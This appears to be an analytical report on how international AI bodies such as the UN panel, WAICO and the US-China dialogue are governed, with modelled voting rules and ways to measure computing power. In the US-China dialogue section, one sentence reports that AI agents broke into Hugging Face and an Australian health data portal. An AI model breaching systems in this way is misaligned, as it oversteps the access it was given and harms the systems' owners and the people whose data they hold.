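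The United States has some reasons to accept partners. They would share the cost, which Forethought expects to be enormous, and help secure the supply of chips. The Netherlands and other suppliers could also threaten to withhold chip-making equipment, but this would work only if American leaders took such a threat from military allies seriously. Forethought concedes that many of the threats it lists look unlikely today. It describes the plan as work in progress that is almost certainly wrong in its details, and acknowledges that the choice of founders is unjust to most of the world's population.

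### The UN panel and the American vote

The UN General Assembly created two AI bodies by consensus on 26 August 2025, according to *The UN approves the creation of a Scientific Panel* (2025), from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who write a yearly report on AI's risks and benefits. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting where governments discuss how to govern AI. The United States did not call for a vote on the resolution. But at the same meeting it cast the only vote against a different text, on cooperation with a group of former Soviet states, according to the UN's *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

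The Secretary-General proposes the panel's members and the Assembly appoints them. Members serve as individuals, not for their governments, and no more than two can have the same nationality. The United States and China, where most of the leading AI companies are based, can therefore each have at most two of the 40 members, and neither can veto the list.

The United States soon hardened its position. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, told the Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to take central control of AI. When the Secretary-General's list reached the Assembly on 12 February 2026, the United States asked for a recorded vote, according to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2. Newsday reports that the United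 States and Paraguay voted no, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 of the 193 members did not vote.

The United States lost the vote by a large margin but gave up very little. The panel reviews existing research, so it does not need access to American companies, and it cannot demand it. The Global Dialogue, which first met in July 2026, cannot make binding rules. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, notes that governments at the United Nations are not discussing a treaty to regulate AI.

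### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China wants a separate organisation with its own members, staff and budget. It proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in 2025, and 29 states signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The signatories include Belarus, Brazil, Cuba, Russia, Serbia, Venezuela, ten African countries and twelve Asian countries, according to Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*. The list published by the Russian outlet 360.ru does not include the United States, India, Japan or any member of the European Union.

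Guterres attended the launch and said "every nation needs a seat at the table", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Brunei, Iran, Sudan, Togo and Vietnam signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November the organisation had 38 founding members, China's foreign ministry told Xinhua.

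WAICO's Council makes decisions and its Secretariat carries them out. According to Magliveras, at least two thirds of the members must attend the Council's plenary sessions, and they must try for consensus. If they fail, a proposal passes with two thirds of the members present and voting. No state has a reserved seat, extra votes or a veto. Members pay according to contribution classes borrowed from the Universal Postal Union, which coordinates international mail, so rich states can pay more without getting more votes.

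If all 38 signatories join and vote, a proposal needs 26 votes and any 13 members can block it. But the Council can meet with only 26 members present, and then 18 votes, fewer than half the full membership, are enough.

The agreement takes effect once three states ratify it, and Magliveras worries about what might happen if few others follow. With three members, two could hold a meeting and decide everything. He calculates that a single yes vote would be enough, but this is true only if the other member present abstains. China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, according to *Beijing Daily* (2026), and Russia's government accepted it later that month, according to the state broadcaster Vesti. Klerk.ru, a Russian business site, gives 26 November as the date the agreement enters into force, but it gives the same date for the Russian decree and may have confused the two.

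China has one vote in 38, or 2.6% of the power on either index. Its actual influence will probably be much greater, because it proposed WAICO, hosts the headquarters and is the only signatory with companies close to the front of the field. The organisation's tasks include matching countries that need AI technology with those that can supply it, and helping members train their own experts. Governments that joined for these benefits would have good reason not to vote against China, the main supplier.

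Equal votes also have few drawbacks for China while the organisation mainly shares technology and coordinates policy. Magliveras thinks the organisation could later adopt binding rules without a new treaty, and China might then regret having no veto. Like any other member, China could leave with a year's notice. Magliveras does not describe how members could amend the agreement.

Any state can join WAICO if the Council approves its application. If the usual voting rule applies, one hostile member could not block an applicant the way China has blocked India from joining the Nuclear Suppliers Group. But Magliveras expects WAICO to attract mainly states in Asia, Africa and perhaps Latin America. The European Union has its own AI law and has little reason to join.

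### Direct cooperation between governments

The United States has preferred to deal with other governments directly. In November 2024, national AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test AI models, formed an international network. Its founding members were Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United States and the European Union. China was not a founding member. The network has no treaty and cannot give its members orders, and much of the useful work happens between pairs of members. For example, the American and British institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) cites their report on the test.

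In September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the White House announced a U.S.-China "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on AI that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The two governments also agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. According to the Greek technology outlet InfoCom (2026), the announcement did not settle which incidents would count, what each side would have to disclose or when the channel would open.

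Experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected no agreement on wider governance. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said both governments would first have to make their own companies report incidents, then agree on how serious an incident must be before one side tells the other. Chris McGuire, a former American official, thought the summit's modest results might be about as much as current relations allow. Trump has made clear that he does not want to share the American lead in AI with China.

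The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November that the two countries had begun the dialogue and were establishing the channel, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He also expected them to compare methods for testing advanced models before release. This could improve each country's tests, but it would not give either country the right to test the other's models.

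The dialogue has only two participants, so each government can block anything the other proposes. This makes the dialogue easy to join, but it leaves out other countries that AI incidents might harm. According to VOA, nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI's models recently broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Australia said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. The channel as announced would not entitle Australia to a warning about future incidents.

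### What governments have accepted

The table compares the bodies that governments have created with two proposals: Forethought's joint project, which has detailed voting rules, and OpenAI's agency, which has none.

| Body | Who takes part | How it decides | Who can block a decision | Who can change the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts | The General Assembly appoints members from the Secretary-General's list | No single state can block the appointments | The General Assembly |
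| Global Dialogue | All UN members | It makes no binding decisions | Does not apply | The General Assembly |
| WAICO | 38 founding members, as they ratify | Consensus, then two thirds of those voting | 13 members, if all 38 vote | Magliveras gives no rule |
| US–China dialogue | Two governments | Both must agree | Either government | Both together |
| Network of safety institutes | Ten founding members | It cannot bind its members | Each member decides for itself | The members |
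| Forethought's joint project (proposal) | Nine founders, and countries that buy shares | Simple majority, or two thirds for major decisions | The United States; in one version, also any four other founders | Two thirds of the votes |
| OpenAI's agency (proposal) | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |

Governments have accepted equal votes only in bodies with little power to compel them. None of the government-created bodies in the table can inspect companies, limit the size of training runs, control chip sales or own AI systems. Those powers, and votes weighted by investment, appear only in proposals.

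The United States and China have also not accepted a common voting rule for AI outside the General Assembly. The United States has not signed the WAICO agreement, and Forethought's plan would not make China a founder. Their bilateral dialogue needs no voting rule, because any action there requires both countries to agree.

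## Which designs would suit an international AI body

The founders of a body that could inspect AI companies or penalise states would have to decide how much power to give the United States and China. Most proposals for such a body borrow from the nuclear agencies, so it matters how similar AI and nuclear technology are.

### How far the nuclear comparison holds

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about AI. Most of the works that discuss an "IAEA for AI" stress the model's limits as well as its uses.

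One difference from nuclear technology is that companies build AI, whereas governments built the first reactors and bombs. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that five American companies own over 70% of the world's AI computing power. Google alone owns about a quarter, roughly five times as much as all Chinese companies together. A government that joined an AI body would therefore have to promise access to property it doesn't own. This is a real obstacle, but Backovsky and Bryson's *Going Nuclear?* points out that the IAEA already audits private installations as well as public ones.

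Unlike uranium, AI is also easy to copy. A finished system is a file of numbers, called weights, and a thief who copies the file can run the system without repeating the training. Chips are harder to find than uranium because they give off no radiation. In Iran, inspectors found traces of uranium at sites where work had probably stopped many years earlier, but an emptied data centre would probably hold no comparable evidence of what its owners had trained there. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) warns that an AI agency could copy the IAEA's form "without its epistemic foundation", meaning the agency would have no sound way of knowing what each state could do.

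Defenders of the comparison reply that AI runs on physical machines. Backovsky and Bryson note that computing uses space and energy, and that American controls on chip exports already resemble the controls on nuclear equipment. Hatz cites a study in which Mauricio Baker argues that inspectors could reduce the problem to one nuclear inspectors have handled before, if they focused on chips and developed their methods in advance. Nuclear inspection has never relied on measurement alone. According to *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026), the IAEA learned of secret nuclear work in Iraq and Iran partly from intelligence agencies and whistleblowers. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) goes furthest, calling the nuclear and chemical weapons regimes the strongest precedents for binding rules on AI.

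The two technologies are most alike in their supply chains. The IAEA Statute listed four uranium producers that would take turns on the Board. AI depends on even fewer suppliers, since one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Both technologies also have civil and military uses. But nuclear inspectors can tell reactor fuel from bomb material by its level of enrichment, while the same chips can train a medical system or a military one.

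Governments also disagree about how dangerous AI is. Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, observes that the bombing of Japan had made the nuclear danger clear before the IAEA existed, whereas experts still debate whether, when and how AI might cause a catastrophe. However, the Baruch Plan failed in 1946 even though governments agreed about the danger. Hatz cites Boudreaux and colleagues, who argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once each superpower was vulnerable to the other and both gained from stopping others from getting the bomb.

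Two further differences between nuclear technology and AI matter more for the design of a voting rule. The first is that five states led in nuclear technology in 1957, while two states lead in AI by a long way. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that since 2022 about 72% of AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. The second is that the five nuclear states kept their lead for decades, while AI companies replace their best models within months, so a ranking of the states behind these two could be out of date before a treaty took effect.

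The comparison therefore seems weak as a guide to how inspectors should work, but more useful for predicting how governments will bargain. In both fields, a few states hold what an international body would need, and the other states want a say in how those few use it. But Hatz notes that scholars cannot rerun the nuclear age to see whether another design would have done better.

### Four voting rules on a board of fifteen

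Suppose an AI agency has fifteen states on its board, including the United States and China. The table compares four voting rules, again assuming that each member votes yes or no by coin toss. The last column gives the chance that a proposal passes even though one particular leading state, such as the United States, votes against it.

| Rule | Power to act | Banzhaf index: each leader | Banzhaf index: each other member | Chance of passing over one leader's opposition |
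|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 votes, and each leader has a veto | 12.5% | 20.3% | 4.6% | 0% |
| 9 votes, including at least one leader | 27.0% | 10.0% | 6.1% | 14.5% |
| 10 votes, no privileges | 15.1% | 6.7% | 6.7% | 9.0% |
| Consensus | 0.003% | 6.7% | 6.7% | 0% |

With two vetoes, a winning group needs both leaders and at least seven of the thirteen others. There are 4,096 such groups among the 32,768 ways to vote, which gives 12.5%. Each leader is essential to all 4,096. Each of the other members is essential to 924, the number of ways to choose exactly six partners from the other twelve. A leader's index is therefore

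4,096 / (2 × 4,096 + 13 × 924) = 20.3%.

If one leader's vote is enough, the 4,096 groups with both leaders still win. So do the groups with one leader and at least eight others, and there are 2,380 of these for each leader. The total is 8,856 winning groups, or 27.0% of all possible groups.

This second rule gives a leader little protection from its rival, although it does stop the other thirteen members from outvoting both leaders together. If the United States votes no, China and eight others can still pass the proposal. In the model, proposals pass over one leader's objection more often under this rule than under the ten-vote rule, which gives the leaders no privileges.

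The indices don't show what each leader would gain and lose. A leader has a 25% chance of deciding the outcome whether it has a veto or one leader's vote is enough. With a veto, proposals it supports pass 25% of the time and proposals it opposes never pass. When one leader's vote is enough, those figures are 39.5% and 14.5%. A government that mainly wanted the board to act would choose the rule without a veto, while one that mainly feared being bound against its will would choose the veto. Two military rivals are likely to have that fear and so to choose the veto.

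The coin-toss figures also exaggerate how rarely a board would act. If each member had a 90% chance of supporting a proposal, the four rules would pass 81%, 99%, 99.8% and 21% of proposals, in the order of the table. Only two vetoes and consensus would then seriously obstruct popular proposals. Consensus also works better in practice than either calculation implies, because doubtful governments often stay silent. But one determined member can still obstruct decisions, as Russia has in the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinates arms exports. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) reports that Russia has obstructed updates to the group's control lists since its invasion of Ukraine, and that other members have imposed new controls outside the arrangement.

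The most important omission is whether the two leaders, the United States and China, would join. Without them, a body that included every other country would cover only about 18% of the computing power sold since 2022. On the coin-toss assumption, the one-leader rule passes about 2.2 times as many proposals as the rule with two vetoes, so the vetoes are worth having if they raise the chance that both leaders join by more than that factor. On the assumption of 90% support, they need to raise it by a factor of about 1.22.

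Nobody can estimate those chances well, but both governments have reasons to stay out under any rule. VOA reported that Chris McGuire, the former American official, told a panel discussion that the United States is ahead and China is close enough to believe it can catch up. By joining, the United States would give up some of its lead, and China would risk staying behind permanently. Boudreaux and colleagues draw the same lesson from the Baruch Plan, which they think the Soviet Union rejected as an attempt to preserve American dominance.

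### What could earn a state a reserved seat

A treaty could give seats to the United States and China by name. If it also reserved seats for other advanced states, someone would have to decide which states qualified. The IAEA's members tested six measures in 1988 and could not agree on any of them. For AI, there are some new possible measures and two old ones.

| Measure | Who would measure it | How fast it changes | How a state could game it |
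|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Analysts using trade and company data, or inspectors | The world total more than doubles each year | Host foreign companies to look bigger, or rent chips abroad to look smaller |
| Leading models | Analysts relying on what companies disclose | Within months | Attach a local partner to a foreign project |
| Chip-making inputs | Customs offices and industry analysts | Over years, as factories open | Do the last step of production and claim the whole chip |
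| Population | National censuses and the UN | Over decades | Overcount, within limits |
| Money paid | The body's own accountants | With each budget | Pay more |

Computing power is the closest thing to a direct measure of what a state could do with AI. Analysts already publish figures for it, but those for China vary threefold.

| What the figure counts | China's share of the world total |
|---|---|
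| Chips that Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025, by computing power | Just over 5% |
| Computing power that has ended up in China since 2022 | About 10% |
| Chips that Chinese companies own, by electrical power | About 11% |
| Performance of large clusters in China, May 2025 | 15% |

All four figures rest on Epoch AI's data. The first two come from the estimates of owners and destinations mentioned earlier, the third from Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, and the last from Epoch AI's 2025 count of clusters by location. The figures differ partly because their dates and coverage differ, and partly because they reflect different choices about what matters: who owns the chips, where they are, or how much electricity they use.

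Counting AI supercomputers by location can mislead because customers often use them remotely, as *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out. Fortune (2025) cites a report that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, trained models on Nvidia chips there and planned to take the models home. A count by location would credit that work to Malaysia. It would also credit the United Arab Emirates with the chips that American companies plan to use at a huge new campus in Abu Dhabi.

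Counting chips by owner can also mislead. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade, describes a company in Southeast Asia that imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware and whose ultimate owners may have ties to China. Epoch AI's count by owner leaves out smuggled chips and computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

Chip smuggling may be large enough to matter. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought China the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s (a widely used Nvidia chip) by the end of 2025. Its middle estimate is about a third of China's computing power. The evidence is patchy, and Epoch AI warns that some chips probably appear in both its smuggling records and its evidence from resellers. Official records don't resolve the uncertainty, because China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded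 only $0.6 billion of exports. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat the Chinese figures they use as lower bounds.

States would also disagree about which unit to use. Chips differ in raw speed, memory and how fast they exchange data. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, grew 4.6 times in a year, while computing power grew 2.6 times. A state whose chips had plenty of memory would want the treaty to count the capacity to run agents.

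Leading models are a better guide to which states are ahead in AI, but by that measure only two are. A chart by the writer Dror Poleg, based on Epoch AI data, shows that the United States and China account for nearly all the computing power used to train frontier models. The chart splits credit for a joint model equally among the countries involved. If a treaty did the same, a country with a minor role in an American project could claim half the credit.

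Chip-making is easier to observe, because factories take years to build and are hard to hide. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) tracks advanced logic, memory, and the packaging that joins them. But a chip may have an American designer, a Taiwanese manufacturer and Korean memory, so a treaty would have to specify how much credit each country gets.

Population and financial contributions avoid most of these problems but measure something else. Population shows how many people AI might affect. Under Penrose's square-root rule, India would get about twice the weight of the United States, although it has far less computing power. Contributions show which governments support the body, so a rich state with no leading AI companies could buy influence.

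Of the five, computing power seems the most usable for identifying states that need watching, since inspectors could eventually check it themselves. It can separate the United States and China from the rest, but it is much less useful for choosing a third or fourth state, because all the others together have about 18% of the total and the uncertainty about China's share alone is ten percentage points. States would have less reason to game the figure if it also set their budget share and the number of inspections they had to accept, much as Intelsat's quotas set both votes and costs.

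### Vetoes over penalties, or over inspections too

A state that leads in AI has good reasons to want a veto over inspections. The inspectors would do most of their work in the United States and China, where they might see model weights, training methods or military projects. Some inspectors would come from states with rival companies. The United States has refused inspections on similar grounds. In 2001 it rejected a plan to verify the ban on biological weapons. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues write that it did so partly to protect companies' secrets. The US ambassador also argued that a state violating the ban could still hide its work.

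A body that needed each leader's permission to inspect would learn only what the leaders chose to show it. It would also give up what such agencies do best, which is supplying information. Wasil's essay on the IAEA model concludes that international inspectors have supplied valuable information even where governments failed to enforce the rules. Their findings can be awkward for a great power. In 2003 the IAEA's head told the Security Council that his inspectors had found no weapons of mass destruction in Iraq, which contradicted the American case for war.

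The Chemical Weapons Convention comes close to removing political control over inspections. If one member accuses another of cheating and requests a "challenge inspection", it goes ahead unless three quarters of the Executive Council (31 votes if all 41 members vote) decide within twelve hours to stop it. As with snapback, the stronger measure takes effect if members do nothing. Under the same rule, a board of fifteen would need twelve votes to stop an inspection, so any four members could make sure it went ahead. In the coin-toss model, the inspection would go ahead 98% of the time.

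Even this rule has not guaranteed inspections of a great power. The United States accused Russia of using chemical weapons against Ukrainian troops, but the OPCW called the evidence it had received "insufficiently substantiated" and did not investigate officially.

*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* also objects to vetoes over penalties, because states that have one can shield themselves and their allies. For example, the OPCW suspended Syria's rights in 2021 for using chemical weapons, but Russia blocked tougher action in the Security Council. The usual defence of the Council's veto is that punishing a nuclear power against its will could start a war.

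That argument supports a narrower veto than the Council's. It justifies letting a leading state block penalties against itself, but not inspections of any kind or penalties against its allies. Such a veto would have let Russia protect itself but not Syria. The United States and China might still refuse to join without a broader one. They might find inspections easier to accept if inspectors checked chips rather than models. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues mention hardware that could automatically alert an international authority when it detected unauthorised code, so fewer inspectors would need to visit in person.

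### Fixed seats or a timetable for changing them

The growth of computing power is the best argument for reallocating seats on a schedule. According to Epoch AI, the total computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If that continued, all the computing power that existed when a treaty was signed would be about 6% of the total three years later. A list of leading states drawn up at signing would soon be out of date. The Security Council still gives permanent seats to the powers of 1945, and the IAEA Board, which reviews its own members every year, has tended to add seats rather than remove anyone.

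The case for fixed seats is stronger in AI than it was in nuclear energy. If computing power earned a state a seat, governments would have one more reason to build data centres quickly, which could undermine a body meant to make development safer. Hatz reviews a model of technology races by Stafford and colleagues, in which races are particularly dangerous when competitors are closely matched. States competing for the last reserved seat would be closely matched.

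A formula could also remove a state that the body needs. Epoch AI expects the Chinese company Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps about 1% by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips. Europe 2031, by contrast, assumes that China's share of the world total will rise to about 15% by 2031. If the lower forecast is right, a strict count of computing power might put China behind several smaller states while its companies are still building some of the best models.

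A safer design would treat the two leaders, the United States and China, differently from the rest. The treaty could, for example, give them seats for ten years and reallocate the other reserved seats every three years by formula. The formula would apply automatically unless two thirds of the board voted to suspend it, so sitting members could not keep their seats just by failing to agree. The number of seats would have to stay fixed, or the board could avoid every hard choice by adding seats.

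A state that lost its seat might leave. Intelsat managed a larger change in 1973, when the United States lost its veto and stayed, but leaving would have meant losing access to a telephone network. An AI body would need to offer members something of similar value, such as access to chips or to the best models. The chemical and nuclear agencies offer help with peaceful uses of their technologies for the same reason.

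### A few founders or every state

A small group can agree sooner and share more information. Hatz describes Jeffrey Ding's study of American cooperation with Russia and China on nuclear safety. The study found that, for complicated technologies, the two sides needed close technical contact and a high degree of trust, because each had to reveal sensitive information. Such contact and trust are easier to imagine among a few governments than among 193.

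Some treaties with many members have also had weak rules. The Biological Weapons Convention has 187 parties and no inspections. The Soviet Union joined it and then ran a secret weapons programme that employed over 50,000 people. The convention's reporting system failed to detect the programme.

If a small group of states limited training at home, a company could train its model in a country that had not joined and send the file back. The reported trips to Malaysia show how little a developer would need to carry. China would also view a club of allies without it much as the Soviet Union viewed the Baruch Plan. Hatz cites critics who say such clubs would also widen the gap between states that have the technology and states that do not. Many governments already make this complaint about nuclear rules.

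Another weakness of a group of two is that either member can end inspections alone. The START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons and let each side inspect the other. Russia stopped the inspections in August 2022, and no third member had the right to continue them. The following February, Russia suspended its participation, citing Western support for Ukraine.

The founders could start small if they made it easy for others to join. The United States, China and the main states that make or host advanced chips would cover most of the world's computing power. Any other state that accepted inspections could then join with the support of two thirds of the members. Under a consensus rule, one objector can keep a state out for years. The Global Partnership on AI has already had this problem. Backovsky and Bryson describe how its 29 mostly democratic members spent much of their 2022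 meeting in Tokyo trying, and failing, to persuade one member to accept another country's application.

States that joined an AI body later would have to accept rules they had not written. The IAEA's founders reduced this problem by letting over eighty governments debate a text that twelve had drafted, although the twelve conceded little. An AI treaty could promise a review after five years in which late joiners had equal votes. They would also need some power to force changes at that review, because opponents of the Security Council's veto were promised a similar review and gained nothing from it.

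### Seats for the states that supply the chips

In 1956 Belgium defended seats for uranium producers by arguing that there would be no agency without those producers. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands could make the same argument about AI chips today. If an AI body punished violators by cutting off their chips, these suppliers would have to enforce the decision and would lose sales. They would be more likely to enforce the decision if they had helped to make it.

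The IAEA later abolished its producers' seats, which counts against giving chip suppliers permanent seats. But chip-making is harder to start than uranium mining, so today's suppliers may stay dominant for longer. They also have influence even without a vote, because nobody can force them to sell.

China's more immediate objection would be that all these suppliers are American allies, except Taiwan, whose security depends heavily on the United States. Suppose all four had seats on the board of fifteen and always voted with the United States, while everyone else voted by coin toss. If proposals needed nine votes, including one leader's, those that China opposed would pass 37% of the time, compared with 14.5% if everyone voted independently. Those that the United States opposed would pass only 1% of the time. Real allies sometimes disagree, especially when their companies would lose sales,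 but China would probably assume the worst and insist on a veto.

A separate chamber for suppliers, like the chambers in the International Seabed Authority, would protect them without giving them extra votes on other matters. An AI body could let a majority of suppliers block restrictions on chip sales but give them no special power over inspections. China might accept this more readily, since the suppliers could only block restrictions.

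Either arrangement would have to deal with Taiwan, the most important supplier, which China claims as its own. Taiwan is not a member of the United Nations, and World Trade Atlas, an unofficial site, notes that its source records Taiwan's chip exports under "Other Asia". A chip-makers' chamber that excluded Taiwan would lack the company that makes almost all the leading chips. The World Trade Organization avoided the problem by admitting Taiwan as a customs territory rather than a state. China accepted that in a trade body, but it might not in a security body.
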